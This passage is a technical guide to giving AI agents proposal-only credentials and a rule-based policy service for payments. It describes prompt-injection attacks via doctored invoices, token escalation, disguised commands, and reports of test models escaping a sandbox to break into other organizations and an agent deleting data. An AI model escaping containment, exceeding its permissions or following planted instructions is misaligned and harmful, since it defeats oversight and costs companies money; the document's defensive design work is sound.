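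JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab barred outside agents from transacting in customer accounts. JPMorgan and Citi still allow read-only access through approved data-sharing services, and Schwab is developing its own read-only connection. That connection will use MCP, as Coupa's does. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that MCP also allows writing, so the read-only limit will come from the permissions Schwab sets. Wells Fargo didn't block agents, but its new terms, in force since November 24, treat anything an agent does in an account as authorized by the customer.

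These arrangements mostly lack a proposing class, in which an agent could prepare a transfer for the customer to approve. Bank of America may be moving toward one. The Paypers (2026) reports that the bank has limited agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorize, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

The October restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous outside agents are, partly because the banks also had commercial reasons for them. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its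 own tool for moving idle cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* also noted that, as of late October, there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the agents.

Banks' treatment of their own agents is more informative, because deposit flight can't explain it. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Several banks have since restricted the credentials, systems and activities available to their in-house agents, according to *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a Reuters report carried in Hindustan Times. JPMorganChase told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system,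 that its controls for agents include least-privilege access and "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions".

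## Issuing a credential that can only read and propose

A company that has sorted its operations can give the agent a credential that covers reading and proposing and nothing else. The work has six steps:

1. Give each agent its own identity and a named human owner.
2. Issue a token that works only at the proposal endpoint and at named endpoints for reading.
3. Have the token expire within minutes.
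4. Tie the token to a private key in the agent's harness, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.
5. Block every network route from the agent to the ledger's write interface.
6. Revoke every older key that the agent could reach.

The company revokes the old key last because the agent needs a working replacement first. Until the company revokes it, the other steps restrict very little, since the agent may still be able to use it to write to the ledger.

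Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also recommend least privilege in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released on May 1, 2026. The guidance tells organizations to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed" and to replace long-lived credentials, according to Zuplo, which sells API access-control software. The bulletin from CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, lists privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks, and NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* adds risks from the other software that agents connect to. Zuplo also reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened a project on agent identity and authorization in February, with a concept paper on applying identity standards to agents. Neither the guidance nor the concept paper binds most companies, though Zuplo expects corporate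 security reviewers to start asking for the same controls.

### A separate identity for each agent

Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for every agent, with a written purpose and a named owner who handles approvals and incidents. If three agents share one key, the log can't show which of them made a bad proposal, and revoking the key stops all three. Microsoft also suggests keeping the identity stable and putting time limits on its permissions. The example company therefore registers one identity, `invoice-agent`, and issues it a series of short-lived tokens.

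An agent usually works on someone's behalf, so its token should identify both the agent and that person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another, often narrower one at an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the person, so the receiving system can't tell that an agent is using it. Under delegation, the `sub` field identifies the person and the `act` field identifies the agent.

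This difference can determine whether an agent can approve its own work. Suppose the accounts payable manager, who may approve payments above $5,000, starts the agent each morning. An impersonation token would identify only the manager to the policy service, so the agent could propose a $20,000 payment and then approve it. A delegation token also identifies the agent, so the service can refuse the approval. The authorization server should also leave approval out of the token by granting only permissions that the manager holds and the agent's registration allows.

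Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to consider the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in a chain are for information only, so if a scheduling agent hands the job to the invoice agent, the policy service applies the invoice agent's permissions. Systems record agents inconsistently, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April 2026, proposes using `client_id` for the registered software, `sub` for whoever authorized the work and `act.sub` for the actor. A company that writes its own policy service can adopt that convention now.

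These fields work best when an agent serves one person at a time. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes an agent that works for both Alice, who can see revenue data, and Bob, who can't. If the agent answers Bob using revenue data it read for Alice, it has leaked that data even though every token was valid. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this. The example company can mostly avoid the problem by running each batch of invoices for one manager and starting the next batch with an empty context.

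### What the token allows and where it works

An OAuth token normally carries a scope, such as "read invoices", which limits the operations it allows, and an audience, which is the service that should accept it. A token with the scope "read" and no audience might work at the invoice archive and the payroll system if both use that scope name.

A token that combines several scopes and audiences can grant more than anyone intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. The company may want the agent only to read from the invoice archive and submit to the policy service, but a single token with both scopes and both audiences also lets it submit to the archive and read from the policy service. Those extra permissions may be harmless until someone adds a feature to the archive.

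Scopes are also too coarse for some financial permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of objects. Each object has a type and can specify actions, locations, kinds of data and details such as an amount or a payee. Within one object, every action applies to every location and kind of data, just as every scope applies to every audience, but permissions in separate objects do not combine. The example company can therefore use one object for reading and another for proposing. An authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field, so a misspelled restriction causes an error rather than a token without the restriction.

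The company's $5,000 limit belongs in the policy service, which can distinguish automatic payments from those that need approval. Putting the limit in the token as well would stop the agent from proposing larger payments, which are legitimate as long as a person approves them.

### A short lifetime and a private key

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. A short lifetime limits how long copies left in logs and configuration files remain usable. In Silverlock's worked example, a nightly reconciliation agent gets a token that lasts ten minutes. If the invoice agent's tokens also last ten minutes, it needs 48 of them for an eight-hour day.

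Expiry protects well against forgotten copies of a token but does little to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, although a ten-minute token would probably have expired long before the agent found it in an unrelated file. Expiry also limits how long exchanged tokens remain usable, because canceling the manager's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that the server has already issued from it. The secret that the harness uses to obtain new tokens lasts much longer than any of them, so the company has to keep it away from the model and from any tool that can read files.

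Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, describe how to make a stolen token useless without a matching private key:

1. The harness creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
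3. With every later call, the harness signs a new proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The policy service checks the signature and the time, and checks that the key matches the fingerprint.

A thief who has copied only the token fails the last check, but the receiving system has to perform it. Fett and colleagues expect that a server unaware of DPoP would accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

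A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body, which in a proposal contains the amount and the bank account. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. Silverlock concludes that a harness should finalize the complete request before checking it and then send exactly that version.

A private key also doesn't help if the agent is fooled, because the harness will sign any valid request the model writes. Fett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for web applications, where malicious code running in the page can use the signing key without stealing it. Such code can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value it supplied.

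### The example company's token

The policy service in the example company also answers the agent's read requests, so one audience is enough. At 9:00 the authorization server issues this token:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's authorization server | Identifies the issuer |
| `client_id` | `invoice-harness` | Identifies the registered software |
| `sub` | `ap-manager` | Identifies the person the agent works for |
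| `act.sub` | `invoice-agent` | Identifies the agent making the calls |
| `aud` | The policy service's address | Limits where the token works |
| `exp` | 9:10 | Sets the expiry time |
| `cnf.jkt` | Fingerprint of the harness's public key | Ties the token to that key |
| `authorization_details`, reading | Action: `read`. Data: `invoices`, `purchase_orders`, `suppliers` | Limits what the agent can look up |
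| `authorization_details`, proposing | Actions: `submit`, `check_status`, `withdraw`. Data: `payment`, `new_supplier`, `bank_details`, `journal_entry`, `reversal` | Limits what the agent can propose |

The authorization server signs the whole token, so changing any field invalidates it. The next table shows what happens when the agent, or someone who has copied its token, makes various calls. By web convention, error 401 means the token is missing or invalid, and 403 means it is valid but doesn't allow the operation.

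| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a supplier's $4,800 invoice | Succeeds |
| Propose a $20,000 payment | The endpoint accepts the proposal, and a person decides |
| Propose paying the $4,800 to a thief's account | The endpoint accepts the proposal, and the policy service refers it to a person because the account doesn't match |
| Read the payroll | 403, because payroll isn't in the list of data |
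| Propose closing an accounting period | 403, because the token covers no such proposal |
| Approve its own proposal | 403, because the token has no `approve` action |
| Submit a proposal at 9:11 | 401, because the token has expired |
| Use a copied token without the private key | 401, because the proof is missing or wrong |
| Send the token to the accounting system's payment interface | No connection, and a 401 for the wrong audience if there were one |

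An agent whose credential can only read and propose can still propose a payment to a thief. The credential limits the kinds of request the agent can make, and the endpoint accepts this one because it is an ordinary payment proposal.

If a separate service answers the read requests, the company should issue a second token for it. If one token were valid at both services, an attacker who took over either service could try to reuse the token at the other. The private key makes this harder, but with separate tokens the company doesn't have to rely on it.

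### Tools that ask for wider access

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has had new authorization rules since July 28. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires the server to check that the token was issued for it. A companion page, MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), forbids the server from passing the agent's token on to another system and requires it to obtain a separate token for that system. These rules fit the design well if the company builds its policy service as an MCP server, because the policy service then uses its own credential for the ledger instead of forwarding the agent's token.

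MCP's authorization rules leave gaps, though. They are optional and apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol. A tool server running on the agent's own machine typically takes its credentials from environment settings, which programs on that machine can often read, so an agent that can run commands may find them. Silverlock adds that the rules don't set policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the server has to check those itself.

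An agent can also get a broader token through the normal authorization process. If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs when it first rejects a client's request, the client should request every scope the server advertises, so the server should advertise only basic permissions. When a valid token later lacks a permission, the server should reply with a 403 that names the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then normally request a new token that includes that scope. This is called step-up authorization.

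Step-up authorization can give a proposal-only agent permission to act. Suppose the invoice agent tries to approve a payment and receives a 403 naming the `approve` scope. Its harness requests a wider token, a consent box appears on the manager's screen, and the manager clicks "allow" to get the invoices moving. The agent can now approve payments. To prevent this, the authorization server needs a fixed limit on the scopes `invoice-agent` can receive, which nobody can raise from a consent box. Silverlock proposes the same rule, setting the limit when the task starts and requiring a new task for any broader access.

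### Closing the other routes

The company should block all outgoing connections from the agent's machine by default, then allow only those to the policy service, the model provider and whatever else the task needs. The block should also cover any programs the agent starts. In a survey by the data security vendor Kiteworks, which Zuplo cites, 55% of organizations said they couldn't isolate AI systems from the wider network.

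A firewall can usually tell destinations apart, but it often can't tell a read from a write inside an encrypted connection. If the accounting system uses the same address for both, the company should block the whole address and have the policy service handle reads as well.

Outgoing connections can also leak data. Silverlock proposes a "trust ratchet" that removes permissions once an agent has read something sensitive. In the reconciliation example, the agent can contact a payment processor's support desk at first, but the harness closes that route before giving the agent the settlement report. If the agent then follows hidden text in a ledger memo and tries to attach the account history to a support case, the attempt fails. Cloudflare sells network controls of this kind. Silverlock describes an architecture but reports no tests.

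Network barriers can fail, as they did before the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and exploited software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. An invoice agent has much less reason to attack a firewall than a model taking a hacking test. The incident is still a good reason to combine the network block with a narrow credential, because an agent that gets past the block would then need a key or a second vulnerability to change the ledger.

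No bank has suffered such an incident, according to Reuters, but several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Besides restricting credentials, banks have separated their internal agents from critical systems and moved passwords and activity records where agents can't reach them. They have also limited how long agents can keep working and brought them into the programs that manage staff access. Some are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, which a separate agent identity doesn't prevent by itself. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, in some cases only one for a given measure, and doesn't say how many banks have adopted each, so its report shows a trend but doesn't establish a common standard.

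The last job is to remove old keys. The accounting system and the bank usually have lists of the keys and users they currently accept, which are a better place to start than the agent's files, where only some of the old keys will turn up. Staff should match each entry to a program or person that needs it and revoke the rest. A key that is only deleted from a configuration file will still work, and copies of it may survive in backups, logs or old versions of the code.

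Some routes to access don't look like keys. A browser on the agent's machine may still be logged in to the bank. An agent that reads the shared invoice mailbox might be able to request a password reset for an accounting user registered under that address, then open the link. Moving that user to another address prevents this.

### Accounting systems with all-or-nothing keys

Some accounting systems offer only one kind of key, which can do everything. The proposal-only design still works with them because the company's authorization server issues the agent's token, and the accounting system never receives that token. The company gives the full key to the policy service and to no other program that the agent can reach or control. It should issue a new key for this and revoke the old one, since someone may have copied it.

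Reading is more awkward, because even a lookup requires the full key. The policy service could make the lookups and expose only the few read operations the agent needs, but this adds code to a program that should stay small enough to test completely. Alternatively, another program could copy invoices, orders and supplier records every hour to a separate database for the agent to read. That program would also need the full key, so the company must protect it as carefully as the policy service.

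An hourly copy will sometimes be out of date. If a supplier's confirmed bank details changed 20 minutes ago, the agent may propose a payment to the old account. The policy service compares proposals with the live record, so it will refer this one to a person, which takes some staff time but prevents a wrong payment.

If the accounting system supports separate user accounts, the policy service should have its own, even when every account has the same permissions. This distinguishes its entries from those made by staff. A system that allows only one shared login is poorly suited to automated payments, because the company can't revoke the agent's access without disrupting everyone else's.

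### Proxies, one-use tokens and proposal-only credentials

A proposal-only credential is one of several ways to avoid giving an agent a powerful key. Another, which takes less work, is to send the agent's requests through a proxy that adds the secret. Infisical, which sells software for storing secrets, documents such a proxy, though it has since replaced the product with Agent Vault. The user stores the real credential in Infisical and specifies which host it is for, and the agent never has it.

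Like storing the key in the harness, this guards against theft but not misuse. Infisical's guide, which uses the code-hosting site GitHub as its example, advises users to grant the stored token only the permissions the agent needs. Following that advice provides most of the protection against misuse.

Another approach is to issue a token for each action. A service checks the exact payment, then gives the agent a token that permits only that payment, which the agent presents directly to the payment system. Rich authorization requests can express this permission, and Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example for a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant and account. But their standard doesn't limit a token to one use, so the payment system has to enforce that limit. It also has to compare every detail in the token with the payment.

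One-use tokens also separate the decision from the payment. A supplier's record could change in the minutes between them, and the payment system may not detect this. If the agent held 40 unused tokens for $5,000 each, the service would also have to reserve $200,000 of the $600,000 daily limit or risk exceeding it. With a proposal-only credential, one service makes both the decision and the payment, and the agent never holds anything the bank would accept.

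| Design | What a fooled agent can do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that adds the key | Anything the key allows | The company can tolerate the worst use of the key, as with a source of exchange rates |
| One-use token | The one approved action | The agent must deal directly with an outside system that enforces every detail |
| Proposal-only credential | Submit bad proposals | Ledgers and bank accounts with broad keys, running totals or human approvals |

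A company can also combine these. For example, it makes sense to keep the agent's proposal token in a proxy, since the model doesn't need access to that token either.

### How three vendors divide the permissions

Some financial software already separates proposing a change from committing it. *Create a policy*, in the payroll company Plane's technical documentation, covers the rules that determine how many approvals a transaction needs. Reading these rules requires the permission `policies:read`, and changing them requires `policies:write`. An agent can instead have `policies:request` along with read access. Its request then returns an unapplied "Changeset", which takes effect only if a person with the right permission authorizes it. Accepting a proposed new rule only creates a draft, and activating it takes a separate proposal. This separation is especially useful for approval rules, because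 an agent with `policies:write` might be able to loosen the rules meant to restrain it.

The payments company Lightspark has separate permissions for creating a quote, which sets out the terms of a payment, and for executing it. Its *Update agent policy* calls these `CREATE_QUOTES` and `EXECUTE_QUOTES`. A company could give the agent only `CREATE_QUOTES` and let its policy service execute the quotes, after testing that creating a quote can't start a payment by itself.

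Lightspark also offers a setting called `APPROVAL_REQUIRED`, under which a person must approve all of an agent's actions. This is a weaker safeguard than withholding the permission to execute quotes, because an administrator could later change the setting to `AUTO`. An agent with permission to both create and execute quotes could then pay without approval, subject to any spending limits and approval thresholds. A proposal-only agent also shouldn't have the `MANAGE_EXTERNAL_ACCOUNTS` permission, because creating or changing outside accounts is a committing operation.

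*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter separation. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, and the paper explains the architecture of the company's own product but does not test it. An agent receives a short-lived session credential, tied to a key, that lets it gather evidence and submit proposals. The programs that connect ChainIT to payment networks must reject this credential as authority to pay. Each approved payment needs a separate single-use credential for that exact transaction, and the system reserves room under the spending limit before issuing that credential.

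The explicit rejection rule protects against a mistake in the session credential's scope. If an administrator accidentally added a payment permission, the connecting program should still refuse to pay. The rule works only where connecting programs enforce it, and an ordinary bank interface doesn't recognize ChainIT's credentials. The example company gets much the same protection more simply, because neither its bank nor its accounting system accepts tokens from the company's own authorization server.

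## Building the policy service that decides and writes

An agent with a proposal-only credential can still propose paying a thief, so the policy service has to distinguish such proposals from legitimate ones. To do this, it can use the proposal's fields and any facts it can look up without the agent's help.

### What a proposal contains

In the example company, a payment proposal has eight fields:

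| Field | Example | How the service uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `operation` | `payment` | Selects which rules apply |
| `supplier_id` | `S-1042` | Finds the supplier record |
| `account_ref` | `S-1042-A` | Finds one of the bank accounts in that record |
| `amount` | `4200.00` | Compares it with the limits and the purchase order |
| `currency` | `USD` | Rejects or refers anything unexpected |
| `source_document` | `INV-8831` | Finds the invoice and its purchase order |
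| `purpose` | `supplier_invoice` | Shows reviewers the agent's reason; no rule relies on it |
| `idempotency_key` | `7f3c-91d0` | Recognizes a repeat of the same request |

If the agent instead sent a sentence such as "please pay the packaging firm its usual amount for March", the service would need a language model to work out the supplier and the amount, and hidden text might fool that model as easily as it fools the agent. Commands are more exact than sentences, but the same operation can be written in many ways. When Jing attacked a rule checker for Windows commands, many of the attacks rewrote a forbidden operation, for instance by using a file's old-style short name or by calling Python instead of the usual command. A rule about command text has to cover every such variation. An amount field, by contrast, holds one number, and the service can reject a proposal with a missing or unknown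 field without guessing what the agent meant.

The `account_ref` field only points to an account already in the supplier's record. The service reads the account number from that record, never from the agent. An attacker may trick the agent into putting the attacker's account number in the field, but the service will find no matching account to pay. This also prevents ordinary errors, since a model can get a digit wrong when it retypes a twelve-digit account number.

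*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to card payments in a project led by Mastercard. The system checks and stores the user's card details, and later steps fetch them from storage instead of having a model pass them along. The paper concludes that nobody can tamper with critical information. That claim is too strong, because if a wrong value is stored, later steps will fetch the wrong value. The simulated tests also measured whether the agents completed the right task, and didn't include attacks.

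A rule should compare the agent's values with facts that the agent didn't supply. If the agent reported both the amount of the invoice and the size of the purchase order, comparing the two would prove nothing. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount that depends on a customer's tier and the quantity ordered. The tier comes from a signed token, so the model can't change it, but the model supplies the quantity and could invent it. In the example company, the agent chooses the supplier, invoice and amount, the token establishes who is asking, and the accounting system supplies everything else.

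### From proposal to payment

The service handles each proposal in seven steps:

1. Authenticate: check the token and the proof of the private key, which establish which agent is asking and for whom.
2. Validate: check that the operation is on the list, that every field has the right type, and that the amount is positive with at most two decimal places.
3. Fetch: read the supplier record, the invoice, the purchase order and the day's total from the live system of record.
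4. Evaluate: apply the rules to the proposal and those facts.
5. Answer: return the verdict (allow, refer or deny) with reasons.
6. Execute: if the verdict is "allow", build the payment with the account number on file and send it with the service's own write credential.
7. Confirm: read the payment back from the bank or the accounting system, check it against the proposal, and record the result.

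The facts can change between steps 3 and 6. If a clerk suspends a supplier in those few seconds, the service might still pay. It can prevent this by locking the records while it works or by reading them again just before it pays. If the bank doesn't answer at step 7, it may still have made the payment, so the service should record the result as unknown rather than failed.

The reasons at step 5 give the agent a signal that an ordinary payment tool wouldn't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes test environments in which the tools accept any well-formed call. When an agent breaks the policy there, the call succeeds without an error, and the agent may report that the task is finished. An agent that receives "refer: account not on file" can leave that invoice and move to the next. The reason should identify the failed rule but needn't include the account number on file, which a fooled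 agent could pass on.

### Six rules and two invoices

The example company's payment rules could look like this:

```
DENY if
  1. the invoice is not open (already paid, cancelled or missing)

ALLOW if all of these are true
  2. the supplier is active and is the one named on the purchase order
  3. account_ref is a confirmed account in that supplier's record
  4. currency is USD and amount is at most 5,000
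  5. amount is at most what remains on the purchase order
  6. today's automatic payments plus amount come to at most 600,000

OTHERWISE
  REFER to a person, listing each rule that failed
```

Rule 1 overrides the others. If the service can't find a fact needed to check a condition in rules 2 to 6, it treats that condition as false, so a failed lookup leads to a referral, never to an automatic payment. An account is "confirmed" once one person has checked it with the supplier and another has approved the first payment to it. Rule 5 goes beyond the company's written policy. It catches the $1,400 invoice that the agent misreads as $4,100 if the purchase order was for about $1,400.

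Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for $4,200, and its purchase order has $4,200 left. The company has already paid $310,000 automatically that day. Now suppose a thief with access to the supplier's email sends the same invoice with a new bank account number in hidden text, and the agent puts that number in `account_ref`.

| Rule | Genuine invoice | Doctored invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice is open | Yes | Yes |
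| 2. Supplier is active and matches the order | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Account is confirmed | Yes | No |
| 4. In dollars, at most $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Within the purchase order | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Within the daily limit | Yes, $314,200 | Yes, $314,200 |
| Verdict | Allow | Refer |

Only Rule 3 stops the doctored invoice. The supplier, order and amount are all genuine, so a limit on payment size would not stop it. The service refers the proposal to a person, who should call the supplier on the phone number already on file.

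The fooled agent could also propose changing the supplier's bank details, but the service always refers such changes to a person. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for agents, describes the same attack on invoices and suggests having a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

A supplier that really has changed banks will also fail Rule 3. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a similar rule on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Without the rule, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time. With it, none of 288 attacked runs sent money to the attacker's account. But the rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

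In another 8 of the 288 runs, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permitted. This is less likely in the example company, where rules 2 and 5 require a purchase order for the same supplier with enough left on it to cover the payment.

### Checking where a recipient came from

Some agents have no supplier record to consult. A personal assistant may have to pay anyone its user names, including people the user has never paid before. AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) handles this by tracking the source of each recipient.

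Whoever writes the policy labels the sources in advance. The user's instruction and certain fields in the application are trusted, while free text from documents and tool results is untrusted. As the agent works, AgentCap records the values that each source supplies. When the agent proposes a payment, AgentCap looks for the recipient in those records and refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted sources. A recipient who appears in both the user's request and an email is acceptable.

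In AgentCap's banking policy, the permission `send_money` comes with these conditions:

- The agent must give its purpose as paying a bill or sending a payment.
- The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and other anomalies, must be at least 0.8.
- The agent must already hold permission to check the balance.
- The recipient must pass the check on its source.
- The permission covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.

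The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together. These conditions can conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used their analysis tool on a customer-service policy and found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. They corrected a similar mistake in the banking policy.

The tests of AgentCap used two older OpenAI models and covered 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second benchmark, InjecAgent. "Task success" in the table is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed.

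| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Task success under attack | Change in task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 74.1% to 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0% | 73.0% to 65.4% | −5.9 points |

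The reduction in successful attacks is large and consistent, but each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Even if the 949 AgentDojo cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and an attacker who knew which fields a policy trusted could target those fields.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the model to reply with text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from an unlabeled field. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the last two kinds to gaps in the policy rather than failures to enforce it. That distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but the financial loss is the same in both cases.

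An invoice agent would need its inputs labeled carefully, because if a manager pasted the text of a doctored invoice into the agent's instructions, the thief's account number would count as coming from a trusted source and pass the check. A thief could also interrupt a company's payments with a single doctored invoice. The agent's trust score starts at 0.8 by default, and one refusal lowers it to 0.56, which is too low for `send_money`. The agent would then need about 80 normal actions to recover. The supplier record is a simpler source for the example company to trust.

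### How much the rules contribute

The rules are only one of the layers that protect a system. Jing's study of Windows commands, which also tested prompts as the only control, measured the layers in turn. In the full design, a planner drafts an action, a gate checks it against rules, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. Jing counted how many of 117 disguised attacks got through each setup:

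| Setup | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 115 (98.3%) |
| Rules applied to the command text | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full design | 36 (30.8%) |
| Full design plus operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

A sandbox limits where a program can write, whichever command it uses. It was the only difference between the last two setups, so it accounts for the whole drop from 36 successful attacks to 9. The 9 comes from Jing's model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result succeeded, or 7.6%. That is close to the model's rate, but none of the five was among the attacks the model predicted would succeed.

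The complete setup also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The sandbox caused these refusals by blocking writes to some places that the gate allowed. A finance team could create the same problem if its bank capped single payments at $4,000 while the policy service allowed $5,000. The service would approve the $4,200 invoice and the bank would reject it.

These percentages don't apply to payments, because there are far fewer ways to disguise an action in a proposal with typed fields than in a command line. But the example company still shouldn't rely on its six rules alone. Its nearest equivalents to the sandbox are the network block around the agent and the narrowest permissions the bank will give the policy service.

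One of the bugs Jing found made two kinds of request fail every time. The program turned the error into a refusal, so the system appeared stricter when part of it was broken. A company should therefore test its service with proposals that ought to succeed as well as ones that ought to fail.

### Using a second model as the judge

Instead of using fixed rules, a company could have a second language model read and decide on each proposal. This model could use context that the six rules don't, and might detect, for example, that a cleaning firm has billed for laptops.

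*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a checker is right 99% of the time, attackers can keep looking for the other 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a defending model, like a second approving agent, can also be misled by hidden text. That paper's own system uses fixed rules to block an action, allow it or ask the user.

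Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave identical structured facts to a set of logical rules, a program based on risk scores and a language model. All three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of actions made the results much worse. In a separate test of which tools to admit, the logical rules reached 88% accuracy on 16 tools, half of them malicious. The samples are small, and the language model received structured facts rather than a fraudulent invoice, but the results suggest that the right facts and a complete set of rules can matter more than the kind of program that makes the decision.

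Speed and cost are weaker arguments for fixed rules, at least in payments. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a design in which a model checks every change, their simulations took 74% longer on average, while their fixed gate decided in microseconds. A model's decision cost an average of $0.22 in Jing's tests, which would be $44 a day for 200 invoices. A company that pays out $500,000 a day could afford that, and a delay of seconds rarely matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

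The example company can use both if the model can only make a verdict stricter. When the rules allow a payment but the model flags it as suspicious, the service refers it to a person. When the rules refer a payment, the model can't overrule them. If a thief fools the model, the rules still apply in full. The drawback is false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of invoices would add ten referrals a day. Amazon's agent platform already supports this kind of combination. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) reports that, since June, the platform's policies can include automated checks for prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data.

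### Policy languages

Companies can write such rules in ordinary code or in a language designed for the purpose. Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source, is one such language. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a given principal (whoever is asking) on a given resource, and can add conditions. Rules 3 and 4 might look like this, with the amount in cents:

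```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"PayAutomatically",
  resource is Supplier
)
when {
  resource.confirmed_accounts.contains(context.account_ref) &&
  context.currency == "USD" &&
  context.amount_cents <= 500000
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule. It returns only allow or deny, so a service with three verdicts has to check first whether it may make the payment automatically and, if not, whether it may do so with a person's approval. The policy service also has to fetch the list of confirmed accounts and supply it to Cedar.

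Cedar has no loops and no memory, which lets software analyze a set of rules mathematically before anyone uses them. In an example from AWS, a rule requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers, so it can never permit anything. In another, an editor adds a condition to a rule's exception, which makes the rule look stricter. But the exception now applies less often, so the rule permits more orders. People easily miss such mistakes when they read rules one at a time.

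Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't add up the day's payments. The policy service can keep the total and pass it to Cedar as another value. AWS has also released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules about earlier actions, and that AWS intends the published interpreter for experiments rather than production. It also describes how three simultaneous $2,000 transfers can all pass a $5,000 cap if the rule's running total includes only completed transfers.

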